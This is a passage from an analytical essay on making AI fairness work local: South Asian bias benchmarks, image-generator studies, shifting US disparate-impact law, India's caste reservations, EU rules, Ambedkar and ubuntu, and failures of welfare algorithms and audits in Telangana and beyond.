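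Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) produced the fullest Indian version, *BharatBBQ*, with over 49,000 questions in each of eight languages. They collected stereotypes through an open form that drew 241 responses, kept those that at least three people mentioned, and looked for news or research to confirm them. The benchmark has 25 templates on caste and 41 on region, none of which could have come from BBQ. Some questions name a caste, while others imply it through surnames such as Agarwal and Goyal, which are common among the trading Baniya caste.

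Tomar and colleagues tested five model families, which generally scored as more biased on the English part of this benchmark than on BBQ. Sarvam, from an Indian company, scored close to zero on BBQ's ambiguous questions but showed bias on the Indian ones. The researchers suspect it may have been trained on BBQ.

The comparison with BBQ does not support crediting the whole increase to local stereotypes. One example Tomar and colleagues give is Llama's bias on disability, which rose from 0.11 to 0.33. But 21 of the 25 disability templates came from BBQ unchanged, and none was new. They also added more groups to each template and more ways of wording "unknown", and either change could have moved the score. The better argument for their benchmark is that it covers caste, which BBQ does not.

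Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) adapted BBQ to Bangladesh in *BanglaBBQ* and had to discard more of it. They removed all the templates on race and nationality and 20 of the 25 on religion, many of which concerned groups that are rare in Bangladesh, such as Mormons. They also removed the transgender templates, because the American distinction between cisgender and transgender people does not fully describe hijra identity, and a template linking beards with poverty, because a beard in Bangladesh can be a sign of religion. BharatBBQ already includes Bengali, the language of Bangladesh, but its stereotypes are Indian, so Gomes and colleagues wrote new templates on topics including marital status, madrasa education and home district.

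They tested four models on 360 of the new templates. These are the bias scores for ambiguous questions:

| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All four models leaned towards the stereotype in both English and Bangla. When the text contained the answer, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they relied on stereotypes mostly when it did not. Gemini was more biased in Bangla than in English and the other three were less so, so an English test would not predict how a model treats people who write to it in Bangla.

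Qwen3-8B also showed nearly three times as much bias on the new English templates as on those adapted from BBQ. The two sets cover different topics, so this is only weak evidence that adaptation alone misses local prejudice. The exact scores deserve little weight, because GPT-4.1-mini's English score on a nearly identical measure ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 depending on the prompt's wording. Three students, the same three throughout, decided which new templates were good enough to keep. All four models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

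Scores from different local benchmarks are also not comparable. A score of 0.4 in Bangladesh and 0.2 in Korea would not show that a model is twice as unfair to Bangladeshis, because the questions differ. *MBBQ* (2024) instead keeps only stereotypes that hold in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. This allows a clean comparison between languages but excludes any stereotype peculiar to one society. A developer who sells a model in several countries probably needs both kinds of test.

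For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), native and fluent speakers wrote down 304 stereotypes, translated them into 16 languages and marked in which of 37 regions people recognise each one. Stereotypes about gender were by far the most widely shared, which fits the Korean finding that gender templates transfer well across cultures. When the researchers asked five mid-sized models whether a statement was a stereotype, or whether they agreed with it, none gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, so this test could not be used in those languages.

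### What South Asians saw in generated images

Multiple-choice questions can detect only the prejudices that somebody thought to write down. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues instead asked people what looked wrong to them. They recruited 36 participants, 15 with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh, for two 90-minute discussions each. After the first, the participants proposed prompts for image generators. In the second, they commented on images from four leading systems.

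They described three kinds of failure. First, the systems did not recognise the subject. They could imitate Monet and Picasso but not well-known South Asian painters, and a request for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story, produced a lone man who looked like a monarch.

The second was that one culture stood in for the rest. The prompt "a house of worship" produced an American-looking church. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw the same thing within South Asia. For instance, a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text. One participant wrote that "India should not stand in for all of South Asia". Indian participants objected that "Indian" meant northern, Hindu and upper-caste, so a request for Indian dancers produced upper-caste dance forms.

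The third was cliché, such as showing Peshawar as a dusty street without its markets and old woodwork. A Dalit academic said that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no Dalit songs, dances or resistance. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the systems drew an upper-caste celebration.

Image generators have changed a lot since then, so the individual failures are mostly of historical interest. The complaint about defaults still matters because it also applies to fairness research. A company that tests its model on Indian data and declares it ready for South Asia repeats the mistake that the Bangladeshi participants described. The study's sample has the same weakness on a smaller scale. All the participants spoke English. Qadri and colleagues did not recruit by caste or class, and they think the participants may have been largely urban and upper-class.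 The criticism of how the systems showed Dalit life came from one person.

### Whether the categories ever end

If fairness work done for India doesn't fit Bangladesh, work done for Delhi may not fit Mizoram either. Bhatt and colleagues note that India has thousands of caste identities and hundreds of regional ones that no authoritative source lists. A critic can fairly ask how local the work would have to be and who would pay for it.

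The work for each new country is smaller than it looks, because much of the old test survives:

| | Korea | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ templates kept, some with changes | 149 | 184 | 140 |
| New templates | 119 | 139 | 372 |

Language models can also help write test data, but people still need to check it. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) collected over 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages by having a model propose them and people in 23 regions check them. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) used the SHADES statements to test whether models know which stereotypes are recognised in the United States, the Netherlands or China. The models far too often labelled a statement as a recognised stereotype. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 correctly identified only 13% of the statements that Americans do not recognise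 as stereotypes. The researchers had switched off its internal reasoning but did not expect this to change the overall picture. A company that let such a model write its local tests unsupervised would get many stereotypes that people there do not recognise.

Sample size limits local measurement more than money does. Suppose a lender divides 1,000 applicants by ten castes, five regions and two genders. That makes 100 groups of about ten people. If every group's true approval rate is 20%, chance alone will typically move a group's measured rate by about 13 percentage points. Most of the measured gaps between groups would be noise, and the few real ones would be hard to find. So local measurement needs a rule for when to stop adding groups, and it makes sense to base that rule on the decision being made. A lender in one district can ask which groups there have had trouble getting credit and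 measure those, without listing every caste in India.

Somebody still has to identify those groups. Tomar and colleagues' rule that three people must mention a stereotype will tend to miss small groups, as will the Korean survey's majority vote. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 100 people has about a 90% chance of including none of its members. Groups this small need a direct approach, for instance through organisations that already represent them.

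### The risks of recording caste

The other objection is that measurement can harm the people it is meant to help. If a bank adds a caste field to its forms so that it can audit its loans by caste, a prejudiced manager can use the same field to sort applicants. Sambasivan and colleagues leave the risks of identifying caste in models as an open question. Published test data can also be misused. Bhatt and colleagues ask others not to use their list of Indian names to train systems that guess gender. Mitchell and colleagues require users of SHADES to accept conditions and say what they want it for. The controls are stricter for languages that have few other resources, where a list of stereotypes could make up a large share of the available data.

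Letting respondents stay anonymous protects them but can weaken the evidence. Tomar and colleagues did not require respondents to identify themselves, so that people could write frankly about caste and religion. As a result, nobody can fully check whether the stereotypes about Dalits came from Dalits, who know which ones do damage, or from people who merely repeat them.

Much of the testing needs no personal data, though. Swapping "Dalit" for "Brahmin" in a sentence, or one surname for another on an invented job application, shows how a system responds to caste without recording anyone's caste. Auditors can learn a good deal of what they want to know about language models and CV-screening software this way.

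Testing with invented applicants does not work as well for lending. Some Indian loan apps judged applicants by their text messages, their calls and whether they had more than 58 contacts in their phones, and an auditor cannot invent a realistic Dalit phone history. To find out whether qualified Dalits get loans as often as others, someone has to know which real applicants are Dalits. Guessing from surnames avoids asking them, but wrong guesses shrink the measured gap, as shared phones do, and a guess about someone's caste can endanger them as much as a record of it. An outside auditor could hold the caste records and give the bank only the rates for each group, as long as no group is so small that the rate identifies its members. That would keep the records from a prejudiced manager, but a government with the power to demand them could still get them.

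## The case for starting from local law and ideas of justice

Good categories and test data can show how an Indian bank treats Dalits, but someone still has to decide what treatment would be fair. Supporters of a legal approach think common metrics reflect one country's idea of fairness. As Sambasivan and colleagues note, researchers have tried to turn American discrimination law into statistics since the late 1960s, and fairness research took terms such as "disparate impact" from that law. On this view, designers should derive the fairness criterion from the law and ideas of justice of the society where a system will run, even if the result looks nothing like a parity constraint.

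Equal opportunity might be a good standard for Indian lending regardless of who proposed it, because a metric's origin does not determine where it is valid. The case for starting from local law is stronger where two countries' laws impose incompatible requirements on the same system, as American and Indian law now do.

### From a federal guideline to a software default

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that it covers more than deliberate discrimination. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. A neutral practice with this effect has a "disparate impact".

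In 1978, four US federal agencies issued guidelines on how they would judge hiring tests. The agencies would generally regard a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The rule helped officials with limited time decide which employers to look at, but failing it did not make an employer liable.

In court, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

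At the first step, according to Watkins, McKenna and Chen, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example, group A receives 140 places and group B receives 60, and their selection rates of 23.3% and 15% have a ratio of 0.64. The four-fifths rule depends only on this ratio, so at the same rates it gives the same result for 100 applicants as for 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 800 times with 1,000 applicants, but about three times in ten with 100.

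Computer scientists took up the ratio and left the three steps behind. In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues defined disparate impact as

$$\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{minority})}{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

Watkins, McKenna and Chen describe how the rule changed between the guidelines and the formula. In the guidelines, it was a rule of thumb for a few agencies to use in decisions about jobs. The formula treats it as a definition and applies it to any yes-or-no decision. The guidelines also compare each group with whichever group does best, while the formula compares the minority with the majority.

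That last change matters a great deal abroad. Suppose a country's dominant group is a minority, as white South Africans were under apartheid, and an employer selects 50% of applicants from that group and 10% of everyone else. The ratio is 0.2 under the guidelines, which clearly fails, but 5 under the formula, which counts as no disparate impact. Some toolkits avoid this by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

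The formula's result also depends on which outcome the user counts. In the example with 140 and 60 places, the rejection rates are 76.7% and 85%, and their ratio is 0.90. An auditor who compared rejection rates would pass the same decisions that fail on selection rates.

Of the seven tools that Watkins, McKenna and Chen surveyed in February 2022, six suggested the 80% threshold from American guidelines. Aequitas, an open-source audit tool, also applied it to metrics the guidelines don't support, including false-positive rates. The seventh tool, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold. Watkins, McKenna and Chen mention a data scientist who looked for one there, then took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 instead. People seem to want a number and to use the American one because it is available.

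### American enforcement since April 2025

The United States is now abandoning much of the law behind that number. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate-impact liability. The order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate-impact claims from its work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

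Other agencies have followed. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory based on their effects alone (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

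The fullest argument for the change is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9. The Office considers the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of what the employer probably intended. It argues that this pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

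The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. Someone rejected by a hiring model can rarely prove either, since only the employer or the vendor can retrain the model and compare the results.

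Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the other side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Disparate-impact law lets workers question whether a screening device measures what the job requires, without having to find a culprit. This seems right for hiring software, because a model has no motive to uncover and its buyer may not know that it disadvantages anyone.

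Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal a statute. But the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's timetable put final action in November 2026 and the effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Seyfarth Shaw notes that a separate proposal would end the government's most comprehensive source of data on the race and sex of American workers. In October 2026 the Supreme Court also agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Maryland. The justices will consider whether a group allegedly targeted by a race-neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove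 intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

These events support the legal approach by showing how quickly a threshold fixed in software can lose its legal basis, but they also make the approach harder to follow. In 2024, a developer building American law into a hiring model would have aimed to narrow racial gaps. The Office of Legal Counsel now maintains that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, an employer who retrained a model to narrow a racial gap could be breaking the law, even if the model never used anyone's race.

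### How India's reservations allocate places

An Indian public university that ignored caste when allocating places would break the law. Articles 14 to 18 of India's constitution provide for affirmative action but, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) observes, contain no formula for it. The Supreme Court has supplied much of the method. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021) sets out the two kinds of reservation that the court distinguished in *Indra Sawhney* (1992). Vertical reservations, under Article 16(4), are for caste and tribal groups. Horizontal reservations cut across these and are for groups such as women and disabled people.

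Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*, give the current vertical shares:

| Category | Share of places |
|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes (the official category for most Dalits) | 15% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% |
| Other Backward Classes | 27% |
| Economically Weaker Sections (poorer people outside the other three) | 10% |
| Open to everyone | 40.5% |

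Vertical reservations are "over and above" the places that members of a group win on merit. Institutions fill the open places first, considering all applicants by merit, so a Dalit applicant who wins an open place does not use up a reserved one. Horizontal reservations are minimum guarantees, so a woman who gets in on merit counts towards the women's quota.

The difference is large. Return to the 1,000 applicants for 200 places, with 300 qualified people in group A and 100 in group B. Assume that qualified people outrank unqualified ones and that the qualified members of both groups are spread evenly through the ranking. Reserve 30% of the places, or 60, for group B:

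| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Selection rates | Lower rate ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 150 | 50 | 25% and 12.5% | 0.50 |
| Minimum guarantee | 140 | 60 | 23.3% and 15% | 0.64 |
| Over and above | 105 | 95 | 17.5% and 23.75% | 0.74 |

India's quotas for women guarantee a minimum, so the 50 members of B who would have got in anyway count towards the 60 reserved places. A 30% quota of this kind gives A 140 places and B 60. Under a caste quota, the reserved places are added to any open places the group wins. B would then win 35 of the 140 open places and receive all 60 reserved ones, for a total of 95, and A would get 105. Both results fail the four-fifths rule, but the group with the low selection rate is B under the women's quota and A under the caste quota. A toolkit that adjusted either result to pass the rule would put the university in breach of Indian law.

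A parity constraint cannot express how India's reservations work, because it sets a relation between rates regardless of how people got their places. Under a reservation, the outcome depends on the order in which the university fills its places and on the rules for unfilled ones. Unfilled places reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes cannot go to anyone else. Unfilled university places reserved for Other Backward Classes can go to other applicants, but unfilled government jobs reserved for the same group cannot.

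Quotas for overlapping groups also need a counting rule. Disabled people have a 4% reservation, which includes 1% for people who are blind or have low vision. Filling 100 posts requires at least four disabled people if a blind applicant counts towards both quotas, and five if each person counts only once. Aygün and Turhan report that the law does not settle which method is right, and that authorities have used both.

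Applicants also have preferences among institutions, which a classifier cannot take into account. They apply to several institutions, and each acceptance affects which places are open to others. Economists call this a matching problem. In the mechanism Aygün and Turhan propose, applicants first apply to their top choice. Each institution provisionally holds the best set of applicants its quotas allow and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone the institution was holding. The process ends when no rejected applicant has another institution to apply to. Aygün and Turhan prove that applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences, and that an applicant loses a place they wanted to someone with a lower score only if that person has a horizontal reservation the applicant lacks.

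An applicant may care which kind of place they get. Some prefer an open place because reserved ones carry a stigma, while others prefer a reserved place because it brings a scholarship. Indian authorities ask applicants to rank only institutions, so a member of the Other Backward Classes who would rather have an open place at their second-choice institution than a reserved one at their first can express this only by not disclosing their category, which they are entitled to do. Group membership in these records is therefore partly a choice, although fairness metrics treat it as a fixed fact about a person. An auditor would count applicants who did not disclose their category as members of the general category.

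Ordinary fairness testing is still needed, because reservations take the merit ranking as given, and an AI system may now produce that ranking, for instance by grading essays. Suppose the system marks down group B's way of writing so badly that none of its members win an open place. Group B then gets its 60 reserved places but loses the other 35. An inspector who checked only the quota would find full compliance. Finding the fault would require testing the scores with local data that can reveal prejudice against a dialect.

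Reservations also apply only to government jobs, public education and elected bodies, not to private banks or employers. Aygün and Turhan cite evidence of caste discrimination in the private job market, and India has no general statute like Title VII for private employment. A lender that wants to start from Indian law will find a detailed rule for university places but very little about loans. It could treat reservations as a sign of the values behind Indian law and apply the idea to credit, but that would be the lender's own extension of the law.

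Brazil, like India, prefers quotas. A 2012 law reserves half the places at Brazil's federal universities for pupils from public schools. It divides those places by family income, then reserves a share within each income group for Black, Brown and Indigenous applicants in proportion to their numbers in the population. Demographic parity, by contrast, compares selection rates among the people who applied. If few members of a group apply because they expect rejection, giving the group very few places can satisfy demographic parity but not a population quota.

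### Europe's open standard and France's missing data

European Union law has a concept close to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive does not set a ratio for how large the disadvantage must be.

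Judges have been reluctant to add a fixed threshold for discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court thought this gap too small, on its face, to suggest discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted over a long period. A fixed threshold applied to one year's data cannot account for how long a gap has lasted.

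Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), argued that this flexibility is deliberate and that engineers should not replace it with a threshold of their own. They proposed giving judges a standard statistic and leaving the verdict to them. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, both overall and among people who share some relevant characteristic.

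The division into 140 and 60 places shows why the second comparison matters. Group B makes up 42.5% of the rejected applicants and 30% of the accepted ones, so overall B is at a disadvantage. Among qualified applicants, B makes up 20% of the rejected and 30% of the accepted, so the disadvantage falls on A. A court would have to decide whether the test of qualification was fair before it knew which comparison to rely on. This makes European law harder to automate than the American four-fifths rule, although the same difficulty exists under that rule and is only obscured by its threshold.

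European law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the same court rejected a rule in Bremen that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. An Indian-style quota goes well beyond the Bremen rule because it admits lower-scoring applicants from the reserved group.

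In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but cannot be based on ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of either. French researchers often use the birthplace of a person's parents instead. This proxy misses discrimination against people whose families have been French for several generations, including many from the overseas territories. An employer that has never recorded ethnicity cannot calculate demographic parity between ethnic groups, though French auditors can still test for discrimination by sending matched applications under different surnames.

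The EU's AI Act of 2024 removes one legal barrier to correcting bias. Ethnicity, religion and health are among the kinds of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. But a French firm would still have to ask people for their ethnicity, which French institutions have long avoided doing.

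The same hiring or admissions model thus faces very different demands:

| | Main legal test | Fixed number | Group preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Disparate impact, now in retreat | Four-fifths, as a guideline only | Largely forbidden |
| European Union | Disadvantage without good justification | None | Limited, with individual exceptions |
| France | As in the EU | None | As in the EU, but ethnic data rarely exist |
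| India | Reservations, in the public sector | Quota for each category | Required |

### Ambedkar on caste

Some supporters of this approach would look beyond the law, because it does not contain all of a society's ideas of justice. Sambasivan and colleagues contrast Rawls's distributive justice with the thought of B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution.

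In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), Ambedkar argued that caste divides labourers as well as labour, because it assigns people to occupations by birth and ranks them. Common metrics can miss this. Imagine a job-matching system that finds work for all 100 Dalits and all 100 members of other castes who use it. It places 90 of the Dalits in sanitation and 10 in offices, and does the reverse for the others. Selection rates are equal, so demographic parity holds, and the old order is intact. A designer who took Ambedkar seriously would examine which jobs people got. Sociologists already have a measure for this, the index of dissimilarity:

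$$\tfrac12\sum_j \left|\frac{a_j}{A}-\frac{b_j}{B}\right|$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the numbers of people from each group in job $j$, and $A$ and $B$ are the groups' totals. The index is 0 when both groups are spread across jobs in the same way and 1 when they have no jobs in common. In this example it is 0.8.

Ambedkar also stressed that castes are ranked, and that each takes consolation from being above some other. By default, Fairlearn reports the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, regardless of which groups have them. If four castes, from top to bottom, have approval rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the gap is 30 points. It is also 30 points if the rates are 40%, 10%, 20% and 30%, though only the first set follows the hierarchy. A test for whether rates fall with caste rank would be easy to write.

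Ambedkar's highest aim, a society built on liberty, equality and fraternity, is much harder to formalise. By fraternity he meant that people should live and mix as equals. No established fairness metric measures that. Fraternity might count against systems that satisfy every parity constraint while keeping castes apart, such as a housing site that shows people only homes in areas where their own caste lives.

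Ambedkar fits poorly into a contrast between Western and Indian justice. He studied at Columbia University, drew on the American philosopher John Dewey, and attacked Hindu scriptures that many Indians revered. He also thought compensation should have limits, and told the Constituent Assembly in 1948 that reserved posts had to remain a minority or they would destroy equality of opportunity. India's national quotas now add up to 59.5%, though ten points of that go to poorer people outside the caste and tribal categories. A designer who wanted to build "Indian justice" into a system could cite Ambedkar both for quotas and for limiting them.

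### Ubuntu and the repair of harm

Ubuntu is the southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz stated it as the principle that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, connected ubuntu with restorative justice, which aims to repair harm and mend relationships more than to punish.

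South African judges have turned ubuntu into a requirement that a designer could use. In *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), the Constitutional Court refused to order the eviction of people living in shacks on private land. Drawing on ubuntu, it held that an eviction would not ordinarily be just unless the parties had first attempted proper discussions and, where appropriate, mediation. This requirement was procedural, and the court set no condition on how many people from each group might lose their homes.

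A lender could apply the same idea to software that flags borrowers for repossession. The software could not trigger a repossession until someone had met the borrower and tried to agree on a new repayment schedule. An auditor could check whether the meetings took place and how often they led to an agreement. There is no accepted way to measure Metz's harmony, and a crude substitute, such as the number of complaints, would favour a lender whose borrowers were too frightened to complain.

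Restorative justice would also change how developers deal with past mistakes. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejected 40 qualified members of group B last year, and the company has since retrained it to satisfy equal opportunity. The constraint applies only to this year's applicants, so it doesn't help the 40. Under a restorative approach, the company would keep enough records to find them, then tell them what happened and reconsider their applications. The company would have to be willing to admit fault, but it wouldn't need any new mathematics.

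Pursuing harmony can be unfair to the people who were wronged. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed political crimes. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody in 1977, wanted prosecutions, so they challenged the amnesty provision in court, but they lost. Some people wronged by a company's system would likewise prefer suing to mediation, and a design based on ubuntu would have to let them sue.

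## The case for changing institutions before models

People can sue a company, or mediate with it, only if they know that its system affected them and can reach someone who can put things right. Many people lack both that knowledge and that access. Some critics conclude that fitting a model to local categories or law achieves little where outsiders cannot inspect the system, contest its decisions or refuse it. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that localising model fairness alone "can be window dressing" in India, because the models are so remote from the oppressed communities they affect.

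A small calculation shows how a fair model can produce unfair results. Suppose a state uses software to remove ineligible households from a food scheme. Let $e_a$ be the share of eligible households in group $a$ that the software wrongly rejects, and $c_a$ the share of those mistakes that officials correct. The share of eligible households that end up without food is

$$e_a(1-c_a)$$

If the software wrongly rejects 2% of eligible households in each of two groups, it satisfies equal opportunity, and a test of the model alone would show no disparity. But if officials correct 80% of the mistakes in a well-connected group and 10% in a marginalised one, 0.4% of eligible households in the first group and 1.8% in the second go without food.

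### Food rations in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana runs a system of this kind, called Samagra Vedika. It combines records from many government departments into a profile of each resident, which the state uses to check eligibility for subsidised food, pensions and other benefits. Departments record names and addresses differently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains that such software usually groups records that might match, scores each pair for similarity, and links pairs that score above a cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the system can link a stranger's car to a poor family, and the family can lose its subsidised food. If it is too high, the state misses real duplicates and fraud. A government that bought the software to save money has a reason to set the cut-off low.

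In *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, The Reporters' Collective describes Bismillah Bee, a poor woman whom an algorithm had classed as too well off for food rations. She had waited more than seven years for them. Officials believed the algorithm over her, and when they accepted that it was wrong, they found another reason to refuse. The journalists report that Telangana wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. A better cut-off might have spared many of them, but it could not have helped Bee once officials had found another reason to refuse her.

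The state has a serious defence of Samagra Vedika. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official for information technology, told reporters that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. In a reply published by the Pulitzer Center, he called the new system "transparent and accountable". Outsiders have found that hard to confirm. Public agencies refused to release the source code because a private supplier had rights in it. Amnesty International then planned to test the supplier's general-purpose product with invented applicants, but the price was too high, and it had to abandon the audit after a year's work.

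The Indian state of Telangana planned a single welfare card, with AI-based profiling that would eliminate "human interface" in welfare. In July 2026, two Indian organisations responded with a letter asking the state to audit the system publicly, suspend it until a law governs it, and guarantee human review before anyone loses a benefit (South First, *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan*, 2026).

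### What the Indian experts described

The experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had seen the same pattern elsewhere in India. They described Indian and foreign developers who treated Indians as "petri dishes" and released intrusive or poorly made systems with little research on users and little fear of regulators. In Panchkula and Nagpur, for example, Dalit sanitation workers had to carry trackers with a camera, a microphone and GPS, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera. Making the tracker equally accurate for every caste would not solve this problem, because the women would still have to carry a camera.

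Complaints often went unresolved. One expert described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically through a ride-hailing app. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. Some companies recognised a problem only after an activist contacted their staff directly. Automation had also removed the local officials who used to resolve mistakes, so people whose welfare payments stopped did not know whom to ask.

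Several experts thought that Indians placed too much trust in AI. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to rate it as exciting and mostly good for society. Delhi's police used a face recognition system that reportedly could not tell boys from girls to help arrest more than a thousand protesters in early 2020. Officials defended the system by saying that software "does not see faith".

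Few people could challenge such statements. In the United States, researchers with access to data and software, along with persistent reporters, had helped bring about bans and moratoria on face recognition. In India, technology journalists mostly covered product launches and investments, and researchers often could not get even a system's outputs.

Sambasivan and colleagues propose a programme in three parts. "Recontextualising" means rebuilding data, categories and tests for India and making models work alongside reservations. "Empowering" means involving marginalised communities in choosing the problems and defining fairness, and building systems that work on cheap phones with poor connections. "Enabling" means developing the journalism, advocacy, courts and regulation that can hold developers to account, while researchers publish their data and failures. Sambasivan and colleagues list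 work on data and models before work on institutions, and they object to doing the technical work alone.

The description of India's watchdogs is also dated. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) profiles journalists and researchers who have exposed faults in welfare systems, ride-hailing apps and police cameras. The Internet Freedom Foundation, one of the two groups that wrote to Telangana, files up to 400 information requests a year. But the investigations Rebelo highlights came from independent journalists with grants, not from mainstream news outlets, and the Telangana story took more than a year. India now has people who can question these systems, though much of their work depends on grants.

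### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

The shortage extends well beyond India. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems by outsiders in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Their count includes both commissioned and independent work. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. The total depends on what counts as an audit, and the paper does not describe a systematic search, but even a count several times higher would leave most systems unexamined.

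The paper's other evidence comes from six engagements by Eticas, the auditing organisation that published it. Three were audits of a Brazilian hospital system, a national child-welfare model and a national job-matching system. Only the Brazilian audit is public. The other engagements were a group of emergency reviews during the pandemic, thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific, and a regional study for the United Nations.

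Galdon Clavell and Magaard report four recurring faults. The child-welfare model, which scores children in a Latin American country they do not name, had all four.

The first fault is predicting a convenient substitute for the outcome that matters. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether the state would separate the child from the family. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the developers chose this one because the model could predict it best, not because it was the closest measure of harm. Children therefore counted as safe if the child-protection agency never learned of their suffering.

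The second is a high score that hides poor performance. The model scored 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, so it would rank a child who was later separated above one who was not 94% of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated. The system flags the top 5% of children and detects 73% of separations. In a population of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000 to find 219 of the 300 who are later separated. Only about 4% of flagged children would be separated, though others may need help.

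The third fault is that the system scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information every month, although the developers left both groups out of the training data. The fourth is bias that remains after protected attributes are removed. The model gave indigenous children higher predicted risk even though the developers had excluded indigenous status.

These faults are plausible and serious, but the claim that they are "recurring" depends heavily on one audit that readers cannot check. Eticas delivered its audit report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

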